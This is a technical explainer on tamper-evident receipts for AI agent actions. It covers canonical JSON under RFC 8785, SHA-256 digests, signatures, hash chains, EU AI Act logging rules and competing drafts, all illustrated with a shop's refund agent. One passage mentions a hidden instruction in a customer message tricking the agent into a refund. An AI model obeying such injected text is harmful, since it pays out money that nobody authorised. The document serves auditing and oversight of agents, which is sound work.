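# Tamper-evident receipts for AI agent actions: canonical JSON and content hashing

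## What an agent action receipt is

An agent action receipt is a small record of one decision or action by an AI agent, in a form that lets other people check later whether anyone has changed it. It may hold much the same facts as a line in the logs that companies running agents already keep, but even someone with no reason to trust the company can check the receipt for changes.

Suppose a web shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints. A customer writes about order A-1017, the agent asks the refund tool to pay back 49.90 euros, and the shop's refund policy allows it, but the money never arrives. When the customer complains three months later, the shop produces a log entry in which the policy refused the refund. Nobody outside the shop can tell whether the customer misread a chat message or someone at the shop changed "allow" to "deny" last week. The shop keeps the log in its own database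 and saves 49.90 euros if the entry is accepted. Even an honest shop can't show that it left the entry unchanged.

Microsoft's *Securing AI Agents with Cryptographic Receipts*, a lesson for beginners, describes an audit of a travel company whose agent processed 50,000 bookings in a quarter. The company hands over its log files, and the auditor asks how to know that nobody edited them. A more detailed log would not answer that question. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission discussion site by the maker of the receipt software Vaara, argues that a log can be complete, well formatted and intact and still prove nothing in a dispute, because the operator's own account of its conduct is what is being disputed. The writer has software to promote, but the argument does not depend on it.

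An *agent* here is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a payment service, a file system or an email gateway. A *tool call* is the model's structured request, which contains the tool's name and its arguments, in this case an order number and an amount. The model only produces text, so a program around it, the *harness*, reads the request, passes it to the tool and returns the answer. The harness usually also writes the *log*, a running list of events. So the record of the refund comes from the same software that carried it out, and the record stays with the same company.

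Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), of Ericsson and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that an agent's record of itself can be useful telemetry but cannot, on its own, give a third party evidence that the agent's side can't later deny. They also note that payment logs typically show only that a payment ran, with no clear link to the approval behind it.

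A *receipt* is a structured record of one agent decision or action, made for someone else to check. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) gives a fairly typical list of its contents: which agent attempted which action, when, under which policy decision, and with what outcome. Sahu's company, kriya native, sells software that writes such records.

Receipts are *tamper-evident*, meaning that changes to them can be detected. A database administrator at the shop can still open the file and change 49.90 to 4.90, but the receipt will then fail verification. No receipt format is *tamper-proof*, which would mean that nobody could change a receipt at all. Sahu warns implementers not to confuse the two terms, because anyone who gets the signing key can rewrite the history and sign it again.

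### JSON, hashes and signatures

Most receipt formats store the record as a JSON object. JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) is a way of writing data as plain text. An object is a pair of curly braces around a list of names and values, with a colon between each name and its value and a comma between one pair and the next. The core of the refund might look like this:

```
{"order":"A-1017","amount":"49.90","currency":"EUR"}
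```

Another program, or a newer version of the same one, might write the same three facts like this:

```
{ "currency": "EUR", "amount": "49.90", "order": "A-1017" }
```

Software that reads JSON gets the same data from both texts, because neither the order of the names nor the spacing between them matters. But stored on disk, the first text is 52 bytes and the second is 59, and they first differ at the second byte, where one has a quotation mark and the other a space.

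That matters because a *hash function* works on bytes, not on what they mean. It turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, called a *digest*. SHA-256, the usual choice for receipts, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes give the same digest on every machine, and changing even one byte gives a digest with no visible relation to the old one. So the two texts above have different digests, H1 and H2, and a verifier who compares them will raise an alarm although nobody has tampered with anything.

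*Canonicalisation* is a set of rules for writing equal data as the same sequence of bytes before hashing, so that the hashes match. Most receipt formats specify the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS, RFC 8785), which, among other things, sorts property names and removes whitespace between elements.

Once the record's bytes are fixed, a digest is useful in the dispute. If the shop sent the customer the original record's digest, H1, on the day of the refund and later presents a record for 4.90 euros, the customer can hash that record, get a different digest, and know it is not the original. The customer needs no secret and no software from the shop.

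This works only if the shop can't find a second record that also hashes to H1. *Second-preimage resistance* means that, given one particular input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest. It protects a record that was honest when the shop wrote it. *Collision resistance* is stronger and means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest, even when free to choose both. The stronger property matters here because the shop writes its own records. Without it, the shop could prepare a record for 49.90 euros and another for 4.90 euros with the same digest, show the first to the customer and keep the second for the dispute. By trial and error, finding a second preimage for a 256-bit digest takes around 2^256 attempts and finding a collision takes around 2^128, so neither is feasible in practice.

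A digest alone does not prove that a record is genuine, though, because anyone can compute one. If the customer never received H1, the shop can edit the record, hash it again and store the new digest next to it. A dishonest customer could just as easily invent a record for 499 euros and compute a matching digest.

A *digital signature* closes part of this gap. The signer uses a private key to sign some bytes and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature belongs to exactly those bytes. A customer with a signed receipt for 49.90 euros can show that it came from whoever holds the shop's key, but can't forge one for 499. This assumes that the verifier knows whose key it is, so Sahu requires verifiers to obtain the key through a channel independent of the log. In Sahu's format, the component that enforces policy next to the agent signs the receipts, and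 in Microsoft's lesson the agent's gateway does. Neither gives this job to the language model.

The signature protects the customer much less against the shop itself, because the shop holds the key and can later sign a different version of the same event. Receipt formats therefore link records together and, in some cases, add a fixed reference outside the operator's control.

To create the refund receipt, the harness or a gateway beside it first collects fields such as the tool, the order, the amount, the policy and the decision. Canonicalisation turns these fields into exact bytes, and SHA-256 turns the bytes into a digest. The signer then signs either the digest (as in Microsoft's lesson) or the bytes themselves (as in Sahu's format). Each receipt in the log contains the digest of the one before it, forming a *hash chain*, so if someone edits the refund receipt, its digest no longer matches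 the one stored in the next receipt. The operator may periodically record the latest digest and the number of records somewhere it cannot later change them. This record is called an *anchor*. A verifier who receives the log rebuilds the bytes, recomputes the digests, checks each signature and link, and compares the end of the chain with the anchor if one exists. Sahu deliberately makes the anchor optional because some of the machines the format targets have no network connection.

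### Where the idea comes from

None of these parts is new, as Sahu acknowledges. Secure logging long predates language models, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites two older works for the claim that a chain anchored with an independent party exposes later edits.

The first is Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), which assumes a computer that keeps an honest log until an intruder takes it over. Their design prevented the intruder from reading entries written before the break-in or changing them without detection, and it relied on a second, trusted machine to check the log. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) dropped the assumption that the log keeper starts out honest. They arranged the entries in a tree of digests, so that auditors could check the log keeper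 using short proofs instead of downloading the whole log. This is closer to the refund case, where the suspect is the shop itself rather than an outside intruder.

Formats made for AI appeared in quick succession in 2025 and 2026. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) proposed small hashed and signed records for fields such as clinical trials, drawing on work at Codebat Technologies. In March, Stone (2026) published AIVS, a format that stores a whole agent session in one portable file and can be verified using only Python's standard library. By August, Sahu had listed seven other proposals for signed or chained records of agent actions.

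Nearly all of these are Internet-Drafts, which individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires within six months unless someone renews it, and the IETF says drafts should be cited only as work in progress. A company that says it follows "an IETF draft" may be following a document that one of its employees wrote.

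Tamper-evident records are proposed more often than they are used. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. They grade integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only storage, hash-chained entries, and signed entries. The shop's editable database is at the lowest level, with no protection. Slowness doesn't seem to explain the limited use. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, too little for a customer waiting for a refund to notice.

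### What the law requires

Vendors of receipt software often point to Article 12 of the EU AI Act. As Zhao quotes it, the article requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, written by the developer of the log-signing project Asqav, lists three purposes for these logs: identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, monitoring the product once it is on the market, and letting the organisations that use the system monitor its operation. Other articles of the Act require the logs to be kept for at least six months. Article 12 does not specify a record format, list required fields for high-risk systems in general, or require tamper evidence.

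Some vendors read more into the Act. The Asqav developer accepts that the word "tamper-proof" doesn't appear in it but argues that a log anyone can alter undetected is worthless as evidence. The Vaara post goes further and argues that the Act effectively requires records a stranger can recompute. That requirement is hard to find in the wording. An ordinary unprotected log file can record events automatically for as long as a system runs, and whether a court would believe the file is a separate question.

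The duty also applies to fewer agents than the marketing suggests. It depends on what a system does, and the uses listed in Annex III of the Act include scoring credit applications, filtering job candidates and triaging emergency calls. A shop's refund agent doesn't resemble any of these, so Article 12 probably wouldn't require the shop in the example to keep logs.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, so older guidance that gives August 2026 as the deadline for Annex III systems, including the Help Net Security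 article, is out of date. Systems already on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Two AI logging standards were still unfinished at the end of September 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it reached the final-draft stage in the spring, and Zhao found it still at that stage in September. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international text and maps it to the AI Act. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the entry for the project from the Serbian standards institute ISS, lists a public comment period of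 28 May to 27 July 2026. By late September, the draft's official status was "under approval".

The May draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a clause on log protection in its contents page, so the final standard might still include tamper evidence. Once the EU recognises such a standard, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the matching part of the law. The draft carries a warning that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard yet.

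*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an IETF draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, contains the plainest demand for tamper evidence: "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". An IETF working group on the identity of software workloads has since adopted the text and continues it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims, and Zhao quotes the same sentence from the September version. Adoption gives it more standing than Sahu's or Stone's drafts, but it remains a draft and creates no legal duty. Its section on audit records does not specify how to achieve tamper evidence. The minimum list of what to record has seven entries, including the agent's identity, the action requested and the authorisation decision, but as Zhao points out, it omits the arguments that determine an action's effect. A log of the refund could meet that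 minimum without including the amount, 49.90 euros.

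## What the hashed record contains, and why clocks stay out of it

If the shop's record of the refund leaves out the amount, the shop can later claim it agreed to refund 4.90 euros, and the digest will still match. But every value in the record affects the digest, including values unrelated to the decision, such as the millisecond at which a server wrote it down.

For the refund on order A-1017, a record of the decision might look like this, with line breaks added for readability and H3 and H4 standing for digests:

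```
{
  "schema": "refund-decision/1",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "agent_version": "3.2",
  "tool": "refund",
  "arguments": {"order":"A-1017","amount":"49.90","currency":"EUR"},
  "decision": "allow",
  "reason": "within_return_period",
  "policy_digest": "H3",
  "message_digest": "H4"
}
```

The first field identifies the format and its version. *Action Reference* (Etcheverry and Ives, 2026) includes such a field so that an old verifier can reject an unknown format instead of misreading it. The agent's version matters because a new model or new instructions can change how the agent behaves. Both agent fields are only the signer's claims, though. Sahu calls such values attribution rather than authentication, unless an outside identity system backs them up.

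The decision and the reason come from fixed lists. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) allows four decisions ("allow", "deny", "rate_limit" and "require_approval") and gives reason codes such as "rate_exceeded". These codes are less friendly to read than a sentence from the model, but the model might word the same reason differently each time, which would give identical decisions different digests.

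The policy digest covers the exact refund rules in force at the time, so the shop can't swap in a stricter policy three months later. The last field does the same for the customer's complaint, which the shop keeps outside the receipt because it may be several pages long and contain personal details. Sahu recommends storing digests instead of content because operators keep receipts for a long time and share them with outsiders, so their contents reach more people than those of an ordinary log.

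### Two formats for the same refund

Published formats differ a lot in how much they record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a research prototype that divides each agent action into eight parts, from the model's proposal to its effects. Acta, a much smaller format, comes from an individual Internet-Draft by Tom Farley of ScopeBlind, and ScopeBlind also publishes software for it. Acta is mainly for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and tools.

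| Agent Flight Recorder | In the refund | Acta decision receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: the proposed tool and arguments | refund, A-1017, 49.90 euros | tool name; arguments only as an optional digest |
| Policy evaluation | "allow" under the current refund policy | decision; optional reason code and policy digest |
| Human approval: who, when, and what they saw | none needed | "require_approval" as a decision, but no field for the approver |
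| Execution: the exact call | the call to the payment service | left to a second receipt |
| Effects: the response or error | "paid", or an error | left to a second receipt |
| Context provenance: sources read, environment | the customer's message, the order record | optional digest or evidence entries |
| Code provenance: hashes of the software | the agent and the refund tool's wrapper | agent version, only in another receipt type |
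| Delegation provenance: who passed on the task | nobody | parent session, only in another receipt type |

With only its required fields, an Acta decision receipt for the refund would contain a type, a time, the issuer, the tool's name and the word "allow", but not the agent, the order or the amount. This omission is deliberate, as Farley forbids raw prompts and tool arguments in the payload to keep sensitive data out of it. To make the receipt useful in the dispute, the shop would have to add the optional digest of the tool's input and keep the input itself. The same optional field may include a preview of the input's first 256 characters, which is hard to reconcile with the ban. The refund's three arguments fit into 52 bytes, so the preview would reveal all of them.

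Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the arguments. Their recorder can encrypt the full content of each event and store it apart from the log, which then holds only a digest and a few plain fields. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets the keys to those three. The structure also helps with searching. In tests on synthetic workloads, structured queries for policy checks returned only relevant events, while about 99 in 100 hits from a plain text search were irrelevant. This record is better for a customer who wants 49.90 euros back, provided the shop keeps the encrypted content and hands over the key.

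Neither format includes the model's *reasoning*, the text that many models write before they choose an action. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it because it varies between models and versions, because it may contain private or proprietary material, and because the model provider's contract may forbid logging it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a design for a checkpoint between agents and their tools, also discards the reasoning before hashing, because Fatmi considers it neither stable nor authoritative.

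Without the reasoning, an investigator may lose the quickest way to find out that a hidden instruction in the customer's message tricked the agent into a refund. Bindschaedler and colleagues partly make up for this by recording digests of everything the agent read, so the investigator can trace the harmful text but not how the model responded to it. A shop that is free to keep the reasoning could store it separately and log its digest. That digest would differ on every run, so it shouldn't go into the part of the record that has to be the same for equal decisions.

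### Permission and payment

An "allow" receipt wouldn't settle the customer's complaint, because the policy can allow a refund that the payment service then rejects. Farley warns verifiers not to take an "allow" as evidence that the tool ran. Conversely, a reviewer who finds no record of a payment may conclude that something blocked it, even though the receipts cover only the decision.

Farley therefore wants a second receipt, written after the tool returns, that links the outcome to the decision. None of the six receipt types in the draft does this, although Farley's add-on for the agent framework LangChain produces separate decision and execution receipts. *Self-Verifiable Retention Chain for Payment Receipts* (Hopley, 2026), another individual draft, defines an execution record in full. The record's digest covers the decision's digest, the action's type and scope, the execution time and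 one of four outcomes: COMMITTED, SKIPPED (for a suppressed duplicate), FAILED or REVERSED. The shop can't move the payment to a different decision without changing the record's digest.

The component that applies the policy may also change the request before passing it on, so Etcheverry and Ives keep one digest of the arguments the agent proposed and another of the arguments sent to the tool. If the agent asked for 499 euros and the policy reduced this to 49.90, the two digests would differ.

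Some formats put decision and outcome into one record. Sahu's receipt has a single true-or-false field for success, so a refund that the policy denied and one that the payment service rejected are both recorded as false unless the operator adds the details elsewhere. An Agent Flight Recorder event covers everything from proposal to effects, so the recorder can't complete it until the tool has returned. If the harness crashes just after sending the payment, there may be no event. With two receipts, the "allow" is already in the log, and the shop can see from the missing second receipt that it needs to check with the payment service.

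### One refund, decided twice

Suppose the connection drops just after the policy engine has approved the refund. The harness gets no answer, sends the same request again two seconds later, and the engine approves it again. If the record includes the time, the two decisions look like this (with only some of the fields):

```
{"amount":"49.90","currency":"EUR","decided_at":"2026-09-14T10:15:02.114Z","decision":"allow","order":"A-1017"}
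{"amount":"49.90","currency":"EUR","decided_at":"2026-09-14T10:15:04.371Z","decision":"allow","order":"A-1017"}
```

The first has the digest H5 and the second H6. From the digests alone, nobody can tell whether the engine repeated itself or approved something else. Without the time, both decisions give the same bytes and therefore the same digest, H7:

```
{"amount":"49.90","currency":"EUR","decision":"allow","order":"A-1017"}
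```

The *decision body* is the part of a receipt that depends only on what the engine decided and on what basis. It therefore has to exclude clock readings, random record identifiers, the name of the server that handled the request, and the number of milliseconds the policy check took, for which Acta has an optional field.

Sets are a less obvious problem. If two rules applied to the refund, one about the amount and one about the return period, the engine may not always list them in the same order. Canonicalisation won't fix this, because it preserves the order of JSON lists, which can carry meaning. The software must sort any list that represents a set before hashing it, as Farley requires for the list of permissions an action needs.

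When equal decisions have equal digests, the shop can store a repeated decision's body only once, and the harness can recognise the second approval as a repeat of the first. The shop can also test an update to its policy engine by running last month's refunds through the new version and checking only those whose digests have changed. If the hashed records included timestamps, every digest would change.

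A set of experiments in *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) relies on this property. The system prices each risky action by an agent and allows it only if the price fits a risk budget. Refunds are one of the test cases. Chen collected each agent's requests once and ran them through many combinations of rules and budgets. If pricing had varied between runs, Chen couldn't have known whether a changed result came from the rules or from chance.

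To compare two different policy engines, the shop would have to translate their decisions into one vocabulary, since one engine's "allow" may be another's "PERMIT", the word Fatmi uses. It would also have to compare bodies without the policy digest. Each engine has policy files in its own language, so the digests differ even when the rules are equivalent, and Farley's version of the digest also covers the engine's name.

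If the hashed record included a timestamp, only someone with the full records could ignore it when comparing them. A customer or auditor with only the digests couldn't, because a timestamp can't be removed from a digest. Everyone would also have to agree on which fields to ignore, which amounts to defining a decision body anyway.

For retries to be safe, the harness also has to resend the recorded request rather than ask the model for a new one, which may be slightly different. The payment service has to store the first digest and refuse to pay when the same digest arrives again. Hopley bans random values and new clock readings from the hashed record of a payment step, so that a retry gives an identical digest, and concludes that such a retry can't have a second effect. The digest can't guarantee that without the payment service's check.

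### What the timestamp is for

The receipt should still include the time. When the customer complains in December, it matters whether the shop approved the refund in September or last week, and which policy applied that day. Farley requires every receipt to include `issued_at`, a time with its time zone, among the fields the signature covers.

Signing a time doesn't make it true because, as Sahu notes, the time comes from the signer's own clock, which a dishonest shop can set to any date. Only someone outside the shop can provide better evidence, and *Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026) treats such outside timestamps as an optional addition to the signed decision. But even an unreliable time ties the shop to one version of events, which the customer can compare with emails and bank statements.

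Checking a receipt's age also helps against *replay attacks*, in which someone presents an old but genuine receipt as new. (This is different from replaying a decision, which means recomputing it.) For example, a fraudster might use September's "allow" to obtain another payment in December. Farley advises verifiers to reject receipts older than 24 hours when they are offered as proof of current permission, but not during an audit, where nearly every receipt is old. The limit does not prevent replays within those 24 hours. The standard payload has no sequence number or *nonce* (a single-use value), although implementers may add a nonce.

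Etcheverry and Ives acknowledge that a deterministic identifier can't stop replay, and they also require a signature and a reference to the specific authorisation. An exact copy of all the records would still pass those checks, so the payment service also needs a list of the receipts it has already accepted.

Different events can also produce decisions that look the same. Suppose order A-1017 contained two lamps at 49.90 euros each, and the customer returns one and then, a week later, the other. Both refunds are legitimate, but with the fields shown above they have the same digest, H7. Faramesh executes each action digest only once. When Fatmi sent it a million copies of one request through 64 parallel workers, it never executed the action twice. The shop wants this behavior for retries, but it would also block the second lamp's refund unless something in the request distinguished it from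 the first.

A return number would do this. The shop assigns one when the customer registers a return, so the two lamps have different numbers, and each number stays the same however often the harness retries. An identifier that the logging software generates for each new record would also separate the lamps, but it would separate every retry too. A useful test for whether a value belongs in the decision body is whether the policy's decision should depend on it. The policy should refuse to pay twice for the same return, so the return number belongs there. Which server handled the request should not affect the decision, so that value stays out.

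Equal digests can also reveal information, because someone who knows the format and the order number can hash a record for every plausible amount until one matches. Farley's optional commitment mode prevents this by adding a random value of at least 16 bytes, called a *salt*, to each field before hashing. But with new salts each time, equal decisions have different digests again. For any digest that leaves the company, the shop has to choose between hiding the content and letting outsiders recognise repeats.

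### A timeless decision inside a dated record

The two sets of requirements are compatible if they apply to different parts of the receipt. The decision body contains no time. Its digest goes into an *event record*, which states that this decision occurred once, at a certain point in the log. The shop's log would then contain two event records for the refund and its retry:

```
{"decision":"H7","previous":"H8","seq":4181,"time":"2026-09-14T10:15:02.114Z"}
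{"decision":"H7","previous":"H9","seq":4182,"time":"2026-09-14T10:15:04.371Z"}
```

H8 and H9 are the digests of event records 4180 and 4181. The shop signs each event record, and because the record contains H7, the signature also indirectly protects the decision body. A verifier can see that the engine decided twice, two seconds apart, and reached the same decision on the same basis. The sequence numbers give the order even if someone resets the server's clock in between. The event record can also include the server's name, the latency and any digest of the model's reasoning.

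Fatmi's example log has much the same structure. Each record holds a digest of the action alone, with no time in it, next to the decision, the policy version, a digest of the system's state, a timestamp and the digest of the previous record. If the shop allowed a refund on Monday and denied the same refund on Tuesday, the two records would share an action digest, which would make the contradiction easy to find. If the hashed body includes the decision, its digest differs between the two records and can't be used to match them, so it may be useful to record both digests.

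Bindschaedler and colleagues also separate an event's content from the record that holds its sequence number and timestamp, but for privacy. Their content includes the tool's response and the time of any human approval, so two equal refunds could still have different content digests.

A digest can also make the hashed record depend on time. Hopley's reference for a payment decision covers four fields, including a digest that ties the policy to a record in the chain. None of the fields is a clock reading, but the digest depends on the record's position. If the refund and its retry refer to different records, the same decision has two references. A digest of the shop's whole database would cause a similar problem. Chen's state digest, for example, covers the audit log, which has grown by the time of the second decision.

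### Rules that depend on the date

Many refund policies have a deadline, say 30 days after delivery, and an engine can't apply a deadline without knowing the date. In that case the date is part of the basis for the decision and belongs in the decision body. The harness reads the clock once and passes the date to the engine, and the body records it along with the delivery date:

```
"inputs":{"delivered_on":"2026-09-05","evaluated_on":"2026-09-14"}
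```

Anyone with the body and the policy can then check that the refund was in time. A retry on the same day gives the same digest, but a retry after midnight gives a new one. The digest should change then, because the refund period ends at some midnight. If the harness passed the time in milliseconds, every retry would have its own digest again. If the body recorded only that the refund was within the period, the digest would stay the same for longer, but a verifier would have to trust whoever had counted the days.

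Chen makes this a general rule by barring the policy code from reading the system clock at all. Conditions about time use an explicit input whose time zone and precision the rules fix in advance, and a counter that goes up by one with each action records the order. Similarly, the system estimates possible losses with random simulations but derives their starting value from a hash of the action, the current state and the versions in use, so the same case always gives the same estimate. As of May 2026, Chen had tests for the individual parts but had not yet built a test that reruns everything and compares the results bit by bit.

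If the harness chose refunds for spot checks using a starting value that anyone can compute, a dishonest customer with access to the inputs could work out which requests would escape checking. For spot checks, the harness should instead draw a genuinely random number and record it as an input, as it does the date.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, open-source software that rebuilds an agent's entire state from a log of events. ActiveGraph has a similar set of rules, called a *determinism contract*. The functions that respond to events may not directly read the clock, draw random numbers or create UUIDs (a common kind of unique identifier). Instead, they take the time from the recorded event and identifiers from a generator with repeatable output. They may contact the outside world only through ActiveGraph, and they may not depend on shared data that changes between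 runs.

ActiveGraph doesn't check any of this when the code first runs. A function that reads the clock works normally and fails only in a strict replay that compares the old and new events one by one.

Language models can't meet such a contract because the same prompt can produce different answers. ActiveGraph records each answer and reuses it during replay, so the contract covers only what the software does with the answer. Nakajima describes an example that uses recorded answers and produces 671 events, and states that two runs give byte-identical logs. However, Nakajima reports only a weaker check, in which a second run gave the same numbers of events, objects and calls.

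Both sets of rules apply to the code that makes decisions, and neither bans time from the log. ActiveGraph's events have timestamps, and Chen's permits for approved actions have an expiry time.

### The timestamp inside action_ref

One identifier in Acta, the optional `action_ref`, is a hash that directly includes a timestamp, along with the agent's identifier, the type of action and the permissions it needs. Farley intends it to let a verifier match receipts when two policy engines check the same action independently.

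Suppose the shop sends the refund to two engines, and the second receives it seven milliseconds after the first. If each engine reads its own clock, they compute different references and the receipts don't match. The receipts match only if something upstream picks one timestamp and sends it to both engines. Farley reports a test in which eight receipts from two engines matched a single reference, so the engines must have used the same timestamp.

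Etcheverry and Ives, whose draft is about an identifier of the same name, write that separate components can compute it without coordination. But the components would have to agree on a millisecond, which is a form of coordination. Their rules allow for this, since only the component that authorises the action has the authoritative values, and later components must use its reference rather than derive one from other values.

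The name `action_ref` doesn't guarantee the same formula either. Farley's field names differ from those of Etcheverry and Ives, which is enough to change every digest, and Hopley has a third version. The drafts also disagree about how to write the time. These two lines refer to the same moment:

```
"timestamp":"2025-05-18T11:40:31.000Z"
"timestamp":1747568431000
```

Etcheverry and Ives require the first form. Their published test vector combines it with the agent `nexus-agent-xa12.onrender.com`, the action type `oracle.signal` and the scope `BTC`, and gives this digest:

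```
fdd7f810499f06be24355ca8e2bfb8c4b965cc80c838f41fa074683443d89f5a
```

They include the second form as an example of what not to do. Hopley requires a whole number of milliseconds and rejects strings. One refund at one agreed moment could therefore have three different references, each correct under its own draft.

All three formulas leave out the tool's arguments. A refund of 49.90 euros and one of 499 euros, by the same agent in the same millisecond, would share a reference unless the permissions or scope differed. The timestamp is meant to tell actions apart, but one action can still have two references and two actions can share one. A digest of the tool, the arguments and the return number would suit the shop better, because two engines that receive the same request could each compute it without agreeing on the time.

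## How canonical JSON produces one sequence of bytes

Before hashing the facts in the decision body, the shop needs one fixed way to write them as JSON.

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman published the usual rules in June 2020 as RFC 8785, *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*. An older format, JSON Web Signature, avoids such rules by encoding the data as base64url, a text encoding that people can't read directly. With JCS, the shop can keep its records as readable JSON and produce the canonical bytes only when somebody needs a digest.

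The scheme writes strings and numbers exactly as JavaScript does, so web browsers already contain most of the necessary code. Its designers also wanted to avoid the problems of XML, an older data format whose signatures often failed to validate because developers interpreted the intricate canonicalisation rules differently. JSON lacks XML's namespaces and default values, so developers have less to disagree about.

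RFC 8785 is an "informational" document that came through the independent stream, a route outside the IETF's own process. It has an RFC number, but its status note rules out any level of Internet Standard, so a vendor who advertises "IETF-standard canonical JSON" is overstating its status. The note also contains no judgment of the document's value for implementation. The rules still use "MUST", because a program that ignores one of them may produce different bytes.

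The text of an RFC never changes after publication, so the RFC Editor lists corrections separately in *RFC Errata*. The list has two entries for JCS, both marked "verified", which means that reviewers consider them accurate, according to the RFC Editor's *Errata in RFCs*. One, from 2020, only corrects a section number in a reference to the JavaScript specification. The other, from May 2024, concerns negative zero and affects which records a program should accept.

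### What may go in

The input has to be I-JSON ("Internet JSON"), a stricter form of JSON that *The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) defines. It restricts names, text and numbers. Unlike JCS, I-JSON is on the IETF's standards track.

In canonical JSON, no object may contain the same name twice. The JSON standard only recommends unique names, and parsers handle duplicates unpredictably. If the refund listed its amount first as 4990 cents and then as 499000, the policy engine might read the first value and approve 49.90 euros, while the payment service read the second and paid out 4,990.

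Text must be valid Unicode. JSON lets a program write a character as `\u` followed by four hexadecimal digits, but some characters, including most emoji, need a pair of these codes, known as *surrogates*. Half a pair, such as `\uDEAD` on its own, does not represent any character, and different programs may handle it in different ways. A JCS implementation must stop with an error if it finds one.

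Numbers must fit into *double precision*, the 64-bit format that JavaScript normally uses. It can store every whole number up to 9,007,199,254,740,991 exactly, but not every larger one. The number 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992, so two different transaction numbers could have the same digest. Bray recommends putting larger or more precise numbers in strings.

Amounts of money need similar care because double precision can't store 49.90 exactly. The example below avoids fractions by giving the amount in cents. *JCS Canonicalisation Discipline for Agentic-Payment Receipts* (Hopley, 2026), an individual draft from the payments company AlgoVoi, recommends writing even cents as a string of digits, since large amounts may exceed the limit. Programs must preserve any such string exactly, because reading "49.90" as a decimal and writing back "49.9" changes the record.

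### From untidy JSON to 139 bytes

Suppose the harness produces this shorter version of the refund's decision body:

```
{
  "v": 1.0,
  "tool": "refund",
  "policy": "P3",
  "decision": "allow",
  "args": {
    "order": "A\u002d1017",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "amount_minor": 4.99e3
  },
  "agent": "support-7"
}
```

Here "P3" stands for the policy digest, `v` is the version of the record format and `amount_minor` is the amount in cents. The text takes up 194 bytes if each line break is one byte. A canonicaliser parses it and writes the data out again as 139 bytes, with no line break at the end:

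```
{"agent":"support-7","args":{"amount_minor":4990,"currency":"EUR","order":"A-1017"},"decision":"allow","policy":"P3","tool":"refund","v":1}
```

The canonicaliser writes no whitespace between elements. Any fixed layout would work, but omitting whitespace avoids the need for rules about tabs, indentation and line endings. Spaces inside a string are part of the data, so they stay. The literals `true`, `false` and `null` are unchanged, since JSON allows only one spelling of each.

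The order number has lost its escape code. JSON allows both `A\u002d1017` and `A-1017` for the same text, so JCS specifies which characters to escape and how:

| Character | Canonical form |
|---|---|
| Backspace, tab, line feed, form feed, carriage return | `\b`, `\t`, `\n`, `\f`, `\r` |
| Other control characters from U+0000 to U+001F | `\u` and four lowercase hexadecimal digits |
| Quotation mark, backslash | `\"`, `\\` |
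| Everything else | the character itself |

The RFC includes a deliberately messy test string, shown here before and after canonicalisation:

```
"\u20ac$\u000F\u000aA'\u0042\u0022\u005c\\\"\/"
"€$\u000f\nA'B\"\\\\\"/"
```

Canonicalization writes the euro sign and the letter B as literal characters, removes the backslash before the slash, and changes the capital F in the control code to lowercase.

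### Numbers

In the refund, `1.0` became `1` and `4.99e3` became `4990`. The parser converts each number to double precision and discards its original spelling. The canonicaliser then has to choose one of the many decimal spellings that convert back to the same stored value.

JavaScript's rule is to write a number with the fewest digits that convert back to the same stored value. *Incorrect number-to-string conversion*, an old bug report by waldemar, describes a case where Mozilla's JavaScript engine broke this rule. The stored value closest to 1e23 is exactly 99999999999999991611392. The engine displayed it as 9.999999999999999e+22, although the shorter 1e23 converts back to the same value.

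JavaScript also has fixed limits for switching to exponents. As CommonsWare explains in notes for programmers porting its number code, sizes from 1e-6 up to, but not including, 1e21 appear in plain notation, and all others except zero get an exponent. The RFC's test values include neighbouring numbers on either side of both limits:

| Stored 64 bits, in hexadecimal | Canonical JSON | Case |
|---|---|---|
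| `0000000000000000` | `0` | zero |
| `8000000000000000` | `0` | negative zero |
| `3eb0c6f7a0b5ed8c` | `9.999999999999997e-7` | just below the lower limit |
| `3eb0c6f7a0b5ed8d` | `0.000001` | at the lower limit |
| `444b1ae4d6e2ef4f` | `999999999999999900000` | just below the upper limit |
| `444b1ae4d6e2ef50` | `1e+21` | at the upper limit |
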